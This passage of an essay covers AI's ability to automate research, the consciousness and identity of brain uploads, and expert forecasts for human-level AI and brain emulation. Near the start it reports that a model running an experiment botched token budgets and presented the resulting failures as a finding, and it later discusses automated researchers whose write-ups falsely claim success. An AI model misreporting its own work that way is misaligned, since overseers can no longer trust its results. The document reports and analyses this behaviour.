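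Epoch also gave models its own staff's work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results for six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Epoch graded the output by the standards it applies to employees, so any work that scored below 100% would have to be sent back. The best models scored 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, which left 22% of runs with no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding.

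Newer models were available by mid-November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models in that round met the standard on any task. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to check itself will not fix these problems. Still, the top score rose from 65% in the earlier round to 82% within a month, which is fast if the two rounds are comparable.

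Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, had early access to Fable 5.2 and concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it was "almost" AGI. He used AGI to mean matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe.

### Could AI find the missing idea?

Hassabis may be right that AI needs one or two more breakthroughs, but if AI can do AI research, that need may do little more than delay progress. The leading companies are working on that assumption. According to Latent Space, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had been waiting for.

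AI already speeds up the people looking for new ideas. Newsroom America mentions a November METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from one of two models. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. But both groups had a clear number to improve and did not have to decide what was worth working on.

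Faster engineering helps only up to a point. If a share p of research time goes on work that AI makes s times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If engineering takes up 80% of research time and becomes 10 times faster, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, research would go only five times as fast, because people would still spend as long as before choosing questions and interpreting results. These are also the tasks at which Epoch and METR found the models weakest. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results but thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

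A laboratory might compensate for poor judgment by making many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a method as good as SDPO. Three hundred independent attempts would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 3,000 processor-hours each, they would take 900,000 processor-hours, or nine hours on a cluster of 100,000 processors. This calculation is a reason not to dismiss automated research over a single agent's failure.

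The misleading write-ups are a bigger obstacle to this plan than the low scores. If half of the unsuccessful attempts reported success, the laboratory would have about three real discoveries and 150 false ones. It could eliminate many of the false ones by having a separate program repeat every promising experiment with new random settings, which would require more computing but no new insight. However, attempts by the same model are not independent. If the models keep reusing ideas they already know, as they did in Epoch's research tasks, later attempts may be much like the first.

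Brute force also requires an experiment that can show whether an idea worked. SDPO improved scores within an affordable run, but a method for continual learning might show its value only after months of use, and better research judgment is hard to score at all. The Epoch results therefore give little support to the view that developers can already leave the missing ideas to AI. The results do not show how long this will remain the case, and each repeat of the test will require a new invention because the newest models' training data already includes descriptions of SDPO.

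## Does uploading a mind require a theory of consciousness?

Developers of human-level AI can judge a system by the work it does. In 1950 Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines could think. Someone who hopes to live on as an upload cannot set the mystery aside so easily, because an upload that did their job perfectly but felt nothing would be no use to them.

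An upload that behaved like the original person might still not have experiences or be that person. The engineering case for emulation covers only behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom think that even an emulation good enough to do a person's job would not depend on any strong assumption about the nature of the mind. An emulation with experiences would depend on the strong assumption that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. They add that scientists could learn everything about the brain's parts without discovering how those parts produce consciousness.

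More recent work has not closed this gap. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* lists consciousness among the things that emulations might help scientists study. Schons writes that nobody yet understands how the firing of neurons relates to personality or consciousness.

### How much detail does experience need?

Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* that nobody can say whether a wiring diagram is enough without knowing which theory of consciousness is true. He grants that every mental event is a physical event that a computer could in principle calculate. He also sets aside the objection that thinking depends on a body, since anyone able to copy a whole brain could surely add senses and muscles.

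His doubts concern functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. This works well for beliefs, since a state that perception never caused and that never affected reasoning or action would hardly count as a belief. It is less obvious that the experience of seeing green is defined only by its causes and effects. Mandelbaum compares three theories.

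| Theory | What makes a mental state conscious | Could a copy in another material be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought | The person has a further thought about that state | Yes, because many materials could do the monitoring |
| Global workspace | The state is available to many other processes, such as reasoning, speech and movement | Yes, because the way human brain areas share information is only one way to do it |
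| Biological | The brain's own machinery produces it, including the exchange of information between electrical and chemical forms | Only if the material has the right biology |

The philosopher Ned Block supports the biological theory partly with an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. People briefly saw three rows of four letters. When a signal just after the letters vanished indicated one row, they could name three or four of its letters. Without a signal, they could name only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that people consciously see all the letters but can report only a few, so being conscious cannot be the same as being available for report. A defender of the global workspace theory could reply that every letter was available until the signal came, though not all at once. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that experience needs neurons.

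Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious candidate. He adds that drugs can bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing the brain's wiring. He thinks this means that either the biological theory is right and the usual kind of upload would feel nothing, or functionalism is right but the parts that matter are smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller. In the second case, builders would need far more data and knowledge than advocates of uploading expect.

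The second option is less damaging than Mandelbaum suggests. Two of the three levels of detail that most participants in the Oxford workshop favoured already include ion channels or chemical concentrations. The second option would defeat the plan only if the parts that mattered were far smaller than those levels capture.

His point about choosing the level is harder to answer. Removing one kind of detail at a time from a model of an animal's brain could show which removals disrupt its behaviour, but not which disrupt its experience. If a model without astrocytes behaved just like the animal, a global workspace theorist would conclude that astrocytes do not matter for consciousness, but a biological theorist would not. Neuroscience alone therefore cannot determine how much detail a conscious upload needs.

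Mandelbaum also thinks that an upload without experience could behave differently from the original. Desire seems to involve feeling, so an upload without feelings might want nothing and never start work. On many theories, a creature without desires cannot have beliefs either. Uploads would then be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control. The worry is reasonable for a copy that leaves out the chemistry behind motivation, but such a copy would fail ordinary tests of behaviour. A copy that included the causes and effects of that chemistry would look for food whenever the original would have, even if philosophers disagreed about whether to call that desire.

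He ends seriously sceptical about uploading but doesn't claim it is impossible. People might one day load a full wiring diagram into hardware that is just like a brain, but he would call that cloning rather than emulation.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that the material does not matter comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). He defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same kind of experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of how many parts it has, which states each part can be in, and how each state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. Chalmers means organisation at a level fine enough to settle how the system would behave. His argument runs as follows:

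1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain has the same functional organisation but no experiences.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. The rest of the brain carries on as before, and so does the person's behaviour.
3. Repeat this until only chips remain. The brain now matches the silicon copy, which by assumption feels nothing.
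4. Somewhere along the way, experience must either have vanished suddenly or have faded.
5. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules in it, switched off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has a break like that.
6. If it faded, then someone in the middle of the series watches a basketball game, sees pale pink, and sincerely describes bright red uniforms. This person reasons perfectly well but is wrong about almost everything they experience.
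7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon copy probably has experiences after all.

A companion argument concerns whether the copy would have the same kind of experiences as the person. Suppose the copy sees blue where the person sees red. Chalmers imagines a switch that lets a silicon circuit take over from up to a tenth of the person's brain. Flipping it back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red, yet the person would never notice. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth replies that people do not always notice when their experience changes. Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025).

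The philosopher John Searle imagined the replacement differently. As the chips spread, you would go blind and try to say so, but you would hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that there is nowhere in the brain for the thought that you are going blind to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced would have done.

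Block objects that Chalmers assumes what he needs to prove. If experience depends on neurons, the half-replaced person's introspection has gone badly wrong, even though every part is doing its job. There are also real patients, those with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that such patients no longer form beliefs rationally, whereas the half-replaced person does.

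Mogensen offers a way to reject the argument without accepting either outcome in the fourth step. He supposes that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that there is no sharp line between a brain and something else. He compares the replacement to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually swap the metal for gold. Halfway through, it is unclear whether the statue still counts as a bronze, but it has not become a bronze of anybody else. It would be unclear whether the half-replaced person had the original vivid experience or none at all, but they would not have a faint, pink one. So at no stage would someone who was definitely conscious be wrong about everything.

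This reply depends on two controversial assumptions. If surgeons replaced all the visual neurons first, it would be natural to expect the person to lose sight and keep hearing. Mogensen has to deny this, so he assumes that no part of the pattern produces experience except as part of the whole. He also assumes that consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt. Mogensen points out that evolution led from single cells to people by small steps, which makes a sharp boundary hard to believe. Neither assumption is absurd, and Chalmers never claimed to have a conclusive proof.

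Others doubt that anyone could make the chips. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical. It passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement chip would have to detect it in an unworkable number of places. This objection doesn't refute Chalmers's principle, which applies only to copies that have the same organisation.

But an upload on an ordinary computer may not be such a copy. In the thought experiment, one physical part replaces each neuron, whereas a computer uses the same processors to calculate the states of many neurons in turn. Chalmers tries to cover this case by imagining tiny people in place of the neurons. They gradually take over one another's jobs, until one person does all the work and keeps a written record of every neuron's state. He thinks the system would still have experiences, but this is much harder to accept than the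 same claim about a brain whose neurons have each been replaced by a chip.

### Could a perfect copy feel nothing?

In 1980, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man answers well without understanding what he writes, and Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. Chalmers replies that the man only keeps the process going, so nobody should expect him to have the experiences of the whole system.

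In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) concede that following rules is not enough for understanding. But they think that if Searle's whole Chinese room had the same internal causes and effects as the brain of someone who understands Chinese, Searle would have to name what was still missing. Searle believed consciousness is a higher-level property of the brain's biology. That view does not identify which part of the biology matters.

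Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as being unified, and works out what a physical system would need to have them. Its central quantity, Φ, measures how much the system as a whole shapes its own possible past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, support the idea that structure matters with the example of the cerebellum, which holds the large majority of the brain's neurons. People who lose nearly all of it do not report any loss of consciousness.

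In IIT, consciousness depends on the causal structure of the hardware, whatever program it runs. Each transistor in a digital computer connects to only a few others. Tononi and Koch therefore suspect that the computer would break down into many tiny units with very low Φ, and that even a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. They compare it to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer. However, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain could be conscious if its physical parts had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's. So if IIT is correct, running an upload on a different kind of computer might make it conscious, but improving the scan would not.

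Kanai and Ma question two of the theory's choices. The first is treating transistors as the computer's basic units, when some combination of them might better describe the system's own organisation. The second is the rule that a system can be conscious at only one scale. Without that rule, a simulation might have experiences at the scale of its simulated neurons, whatever its transistors were doing. They claim only that the conclusion about simulations depends on this rule, not that the rule is false.

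Tononi and Koch accept that some of their conclusions are hard even to imagine testing directly. They propose testing IIT on people first, for example by checking whether Φ collapses under anaesthesia, and then extending it to machines. Such results could support IIT, but they would not easily distinguish it from functionalism, because anaesthesia also changes what the brain's parts do.

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He thinks the brain makes predictions about the body mainly to keep it alive, and that feelings such as emotions arise from this regulation. The same regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. Some of a neuron's spikes may protect it from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so its signalling is hard to separate from its survival. A computer that simulates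 all this has no life to maintain, just as a simulation of rain makes nothing wet. Seth accepts that an accurate simulation could be intelligent, because intelligence depends on what a system does.

Seth does not claim to have disproved functionalism. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Kanai and Ma add that those who think consciousness depends on biology must explain what living material contributes. If another material could make the same contribution, being alive would not be essential. The fact that every creature generally accepted as conscious is alive does not show that consciousness requires life. Every chess player was also alive until machines began to play in the twentieth century.

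### Would it be the same person?

Suppose a scanner copies Anna's brain on Monday without harming her, and her upload starts running on Tuesday. The upload remembers her childhood and is sure it is Anna. But Anna is still at home, and if she pricks her finger, only she feels it. Even if both are conscious, there are two of them, just as two people with very similar brains are still two people.

In a second version of the story, the scanner destroys Anna's brain on Monday, and exactly the same upload starts on Tuesday. Some people would say that she has survived, because her memories and character continue, while others would say that she died and left a very good copy. Every measurement of the upload, including a perfect measurement of its consciousness, would give the same result in both versions, so no such measurement could show whether Anna survived.

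The upload may continue Anna's life only if the original Anna is gone. Whether it does depends on what happened to her brain and on what counts as survival, and examining the upload would reveal neither. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard is that the original person could rationally care about the upload's future as her own. They allow that even an exact material copy of a brain might not meet this standard.

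Engineers may still not need a theory of consciousness to build the upload. They could keep correcting a model until it behaved as Anna would have, and the result might be conscious, but they would need a theory to know whether it was. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that minds can exist in different materials. However, an accurate copy of Anna would say that it was conscious whichever theory is true, because Anna would have said so. Chalmers sees no point in running his switching experiment for a similar reason, since he already knows that he would report no change.

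## How far away do experts think these goals are?

Forecasters of brain emulation usually leave consciousness aside and estimate when a copy will behave like the original. For human-level AI, they estimate when machines will be able to do certain kinds of work. Either date means little unless the forecaster says exactly what will happen by then and what people still have to discover first.

### A date made of guesses

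Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that a human emulation needs fast enough computers, a project with the money to buy them, a way to scan a whole brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. His Monte Carlo model gave each unknown a random value from a plausible range, worked out the result, and repeated this 100,000 times.

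| Unknown | How the program chose it |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Centred on detailed models of each neuron's electrical activity, give or take one level |
| Computing budget | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely |
| Price of computing | Curves fitted to past prices, which eventually level off |
| Start of serious work on scanning | Any time in the next 30 years |
| Time to develop scanning | About 10 years, give or take 10 |
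| Time to learn to interpret a scan | A much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

The first three rows determine when a project could afford the hardware. The arrival date is then

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

If the hardware were ready in 2048, scanning in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2055, for example, the emulation would arrive in 2055.

Half of the successful runs produced an emulation before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and three-quarters before 2080. But in 20% of all runs, computers never became good enough. When those runs are included, the chance of an emulation reaches 50% in the early 2070s. When Sandberg used an older set of computing prices, the median date among successful runs was earlier, 2059, but 51% of runs failed, so the overall chance never reached 50%.

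The estimate in the neuroscience row is the weakest. Sandberg could base his estimate for scanning on the human genome project, which also scaled up a method of measurement. He had no similar precedent for interpreting a scan, because nobody can tell which past projects resemble the problem until they know what kind of problem it is. He therefore chose a wide spread and assumed that a solution exists. If brains do something no computer can calculate, or a scan misses vital information, the model's results would not reflect it. He wrote that readers should take the results with "a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

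The model is more useful for showing how much warning people might get. Hardware was the last condition to arrive in 56% of the successful runs. If that happens, researchers would probably have working emulations of small animals for years before anyone could afford a human one. Neuroscience came last in 35%, in which case a single discovery could quickly lead to many human emulations, because the computers would already exist. With the older prices, these shares were 32% and 51%, so the model does not settle whether hardware or neuroscience is the bottleneck.

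### What neuroscientists expect

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed a much larger group of 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of 273 researchers who had published on engrams or related topics, 33 responded (12.1%). Of 3,830 people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational neuroscience, 279 responded (7.3%). About three-quarters of the respondents finished the survey. The response rates are low, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and offered $20 or $75, so probably few people responded because they were interested in uploading.

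Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synapse strengths, rather than molecular details. Only 45.6% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a static map of a whole brain and its molecules, while 32.1% disagreed. These answers are compatible because how a memory is stored is a separate question from whether someone can read it. When asked what else might be needed to read a memory, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

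They then asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions with the method that won the preservation prize for a pig brain. The median estimate was a 41% chance that it would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median does not reflect a consensus. The median was 30% among the engram researchers and 50% among the conference group, but there were so few engram researchers that this difference could be due to chance.

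For emulation, the median neuroscientist surveyed gave a 40% chance that a preserved brain, together with recordings from other members of its species, would in theory be enough to reproduce the original's long-term memory behaviour. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded from that individual's own brain cells. Many neuroscientists therefore seem to share the worry that a scan leaves out settings that nobody can recover from a dead brain.

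The respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The medians were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human date is only approximate because respondents had to choose from a list of years, and the only option between 2095 and 2150 was 2125. The definition was also demanding, since the emulation had to behave indistinguishably from the particular brain it copied, which is close to level 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale.

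Respondents judged their own field's opinion poorly. Their estimates for decoding memories correlated at 0.76 with their guesses about what other neuroscientists would say, which suggests that optimists and pessimists each thought most colleagues agreed with them. Someone who talks to a few neuroscientists and then reports what the field thinks could easily make the same mistake.

### Emulation with and without help from AI

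People who work on emulation expect it sooner. In May 2026 the Allen Institute said human brain emulation was likely "a few decades away" and emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly were three to eight years away. This is not an independent estimate, because it appeared in an article about the report that Schons led, which one of the institute's researchers helped to write.

Schons's optimistic dates are the 2030s for the first convincing mouse emulation and the late 2040s for a human one, provided that emulating a smaller animal succeeds first. He allows up to ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, so his range extends to about 2100. Even the mouse date looks tight, because researchers expect the mouse's wiring map alone to take another 10 to 15 years, according to the McGovern Institute.

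Schons's date for brain emulation, the 2040s, is earlier than the survey's 2125 partly because he is predicting the emulation of a generic brain rather than a particular person's. Their forecasts for small animals also differ. The surveyed neuroscientists gave even odds of a worm emulation by 2045, while Schons expects a fish or fly emulation by about 2034. Both could be right, because the worm is unusually hard to record from, but a convincing fly emulation within eight years would suggest that the survey was too pessimistic.

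None of these dates is based on AI taking over the research. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that have to happen in order, many of them limited by the speed of chemical reactions. The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how long the physical steps would take if superintelligent AI did everything else. It allows 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change over time, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to prepare and scan a human brain, for a total of 7 to 20 months. Its author relied heavily on the AI model Claude for these estimates. The author calls six months very optimistic and thinks the work could easily take more than a year. The essay also puts emulation decades away if such AI isn't available.

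The estimate for learning how neurons change is the least certain. Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before an experiment can start, and the essay allows for two to four batches. That might be enough if it were already clear which processes to measure. If behaviour over days depended on a process that nobody had thought to include, as in the taste experiments, the AI would need more batches and perhaps a discovery. Some checks also can't be sped up, because finding out how an animal's learning unfolds over a year requires observing a living animal for a year.

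If the essay is roughly right, the date of human emulation depends mostly on the date of very capable AI.

### When will machines do human work?

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though an occupation is made up of tasks and so its date should be no later. The forecast for tasks was also unstable, moving from 2060 in the previous year's survey to 2047 in this one.

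Newer forecasts use other milestones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later date in a debate on Patel's podcast.

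| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2023) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2047 |
| AI researchers (2023) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (spring 2026) | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
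| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters (spring 2026) | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a major deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel (November 2026) | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within about two years |
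| Patel (November 2026) | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil (November 2026) | Rapid self-improvement produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil (November 2026) | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates exclude everyone who thinks the milestone won't arrive this century, just as Sandberg's 2064 excludes the runs that failed. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, so people who forecast in November had much more evidence. Nobody knows how far the panel would now move its dates.

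The AI Futures Project bases its forecast mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Until recently, even the group member with the earliest forecast saw only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. The group's reasoning is plausible for engineering but less plausible for choosing what to study, where the newest models were weak in Epoch AI's tests.

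Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but changed his mind largely because of how quickly AI progressed in mathematics. Within a couple of years, AI went from failing at hard problems to solving famous ones, which is good evidence against any forecast of slow, steady progress. It is weaker evidence about work that has no equivalent of a proof checker. Erdil argued in 2025 that automated researchers would still need enormous amounts of computing for their experiments, so better software alone would not cause a sudden leap. This argument supports a later date even if AI becomes very capable.

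### Markram's ten years

In a 2009 lecture, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years. He led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which had started in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer. Later in 2009, Dharmendra Modha, a rival at IBM, announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain. Markram wrote to IBM calling it a "scam" because the simulated neurons were too simple.

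The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung applied the same criticism to Markram's own project, Blue Brain, in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American. He wrote that anyone can run a huge number of equations and say that they resemble a brain, and asked how outsiders could know that Blue Brain was any better. The project had no clear criterion for success. It also had no connectome of the cortex, so it joined its neurons by a rule that treats connections as chance contacts between fibres. Seung did credit Markram with unusually realistic model neurons.

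In 2015 Blue Brain published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex. A human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons. The team later modelled a larger region of rat cortex with about four million neurons. Hughes and Eisikovits write in *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud* that the project closed in 2024.

Markram also helped found the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 as a ten-year programme. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter the next year complaining about its narrow aims and its management, and in 2015 the project replaced its leadership and moved away from the goal of simulating a whole brain. It had cost about €600 million by the time it ended in 2023. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers whose chips imitate spiking neurons, and shared research tools,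 but no working model of a human brain.

Markram set no test for his forecast, so his supporters and critics could both claim to be right. The Fudan model had as many neurons as a human brain in 2024, five years after his deadline, so he was not far wrong if neuron count is the test. But nobody is close to building a model that behaves like a human brain.

### Centuries or millennia

Forecasts of AI progress have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By around 2010 many thoughtful people had become far too pessimistic.

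To estimate progress in AI, Hanson asked roughly a dozen AI researchers he met how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5% to 10%, and few had noticed any acceleration. At a constant pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in total (20 ÷ 0.10 to 20 ÷ 0.05 years). Specialists know their own fields, but to estimate the share covered they also have to know the total distance to human ability. If the true share was 20%, the total would be only one century. Most of them were also judging the methods of their own specialities, many of which large trained networks later replaced.

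Hanson thought emulation would probably come first. In *Aaronson on Singularity*, he agreed that hand-coded AI was far off but expected AI through brain emulation "within a half century or so", or by about 2058. That date could still prove right, but emulation no longer looks likely to come first.

He was replying to Aaronson, who had written in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that human-level AI seemed to need "a slog of many more centuries or millennia". Aaronson's main reason was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that would probably have to be answered first. He compared the situation to mathematics, where someone can state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how far away the solution is. He also thought a field can make exciting progress for a long time without coming near its ultimate goal.

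In a recorded conversation the next year, *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*, Aaronson guessed "a few thousand years", but said his uncertainty was in the exponent, so he could not say whether it was nearer to one thousand or ten thousand. He expected plenty of warning, since AI as capable as an ant, and then a frog, would come first. He also thought progress would come from a worldwide effort, as it has, and not from a few people in a basement.

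Aaronson's views have since moved far from those dates. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years from 2022. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Boaz Barak described five possible futures for AI, ranging from progress that soon stalls to machines that destroy humanity. By October 2026 he was describing AI's effect on his own field under the title *The Mathocalypse*.

### Ignorance is not a measurement

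Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk and the other speaker in that conversation, had already replied in a comment on Aaronson's 2008 essay, accusing Aaronson of mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for "a positive knowledge of its difficulty". He argued that a problem feels very hard to anyone who does not know the solution, whether that solution is five years away or five hundred. Astronomers know enough about stars to be confident that no clever shortcut exists for making one from hydrogen, but in his view nobody knew that much about intelligence.

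Yudkowsky suggested to Aaronson that "5,000 years" only turned a feeling of great difficulty into an impressive number. Aaronson, who had given a figure because Yudkowsky asked for one, replied that this was "basically correct".

Two past predictions illustrate Yudkowsky's point that ignorance can make a goal seem too distant. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", nine years before the first nuclear reactor. But ignorance can also make a goal seem too close. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion power within two decades, and they did not. Yudkowsky's argument therefore removes one reason to expect late dates, but it does not favour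 early ones.

Yudkowsky also mentioned a way to forecast from almost no knowledge. Suppose a project has already lasted t₀ years, and the present is equally likely to fall at any point in its total life. The chance that it will need at least r more years is then

P = t₀ / (t₀ + r),

which equals one half when r = t₀. In 2009 AI was 53 years old, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so the rule gave even odds of success by 2062. In 2026 it gives 2096. The date moves away by two years for every year that passes, whatever researchers have achieved in the meantime. As Yudkowsky pointed out, someone using it would still expect a long wait two days before the machine arrived.

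His own forecast was one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. That forecast has held up far better than Aaronson's, but some of his reasoning has not. He thought that AI depended on fundamental breakthroughs, and that steady improvements in computer chips would be almost no help in predicting them. Much of AI's progress since then has come from scaling, so the hardware trend turned out to be a better guide than either of them expected.

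The 2023 survey of AI researchers contains a newer example of how badly people judge difficulty. Respondents gave AI even odds of succeeding within ten years at most of the 39 tasks listed. They expected it to take 17 years to wire a new house and 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, after three years, so the forecast was wrong by decades even if the proof was not AI's alone. Nobody has yet shown a robot that can wire a house.

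### Which forecasts allow for a missing idea?

Hanson's poll and the AI Futures Project's update both start from a measured or estimated pace of progress but reach opposite conclusions. Hanson assumed the old pace would continue, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up progress and help find whatever ideas are still needed. Neither identifies an idea that developers lack. Schons mostly extrapolates from falling costs and better instruments, but adds decades to his date for emulating a human brain to allow for surprises, such as a need to label hundreds of different molecules.

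Aaronson's old estimates assumed that a great many ideas were still missing. Sandberg's model includes a period of scientific discovery but assumes that it will succeed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* relies on a superintelligent AI to make the discoveries. The large surveys don't show whether respondents thought new principles were needed, because someone who answered 2047 or 2125 might have been thinking of a missing principle, slow funding or the price of microscopes. The AAAI survey suggests that many AI researchers doubted current methods, but it had no question about when a replacement would arrive.

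A forecaster could allow for a missing idea openly by giving its discovery some chance p each year. The wait then has a median of

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) years.

If a necessary discovery has a 2% chance of being made each year, the median wait is about 34 years. With a 10% chance, it is between six and seven. Either probability is a reasonable guess for something like continual learning or the brain's rules for forming memories, and we can't tell from past data on chips or microscopes which is closer. If AI becomes good at research, the yearly chance will also rise, so even an estimate that was correct in 2026 could soon be too low.
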